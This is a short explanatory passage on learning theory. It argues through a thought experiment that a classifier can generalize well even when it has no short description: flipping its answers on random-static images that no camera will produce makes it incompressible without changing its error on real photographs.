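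A classifier can generalize well without having a short description, however good the compression method. For example, an accurate image classifier could be modified by generating a million images of random static from a seed and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to change the classifier's answer. The coin tosses can't be compressed, so almost every classifier made this way needs a file of about a million bits under any code fixed beforehand. But its error on new photographs is unchanged, because no camera will ever take those pictures.
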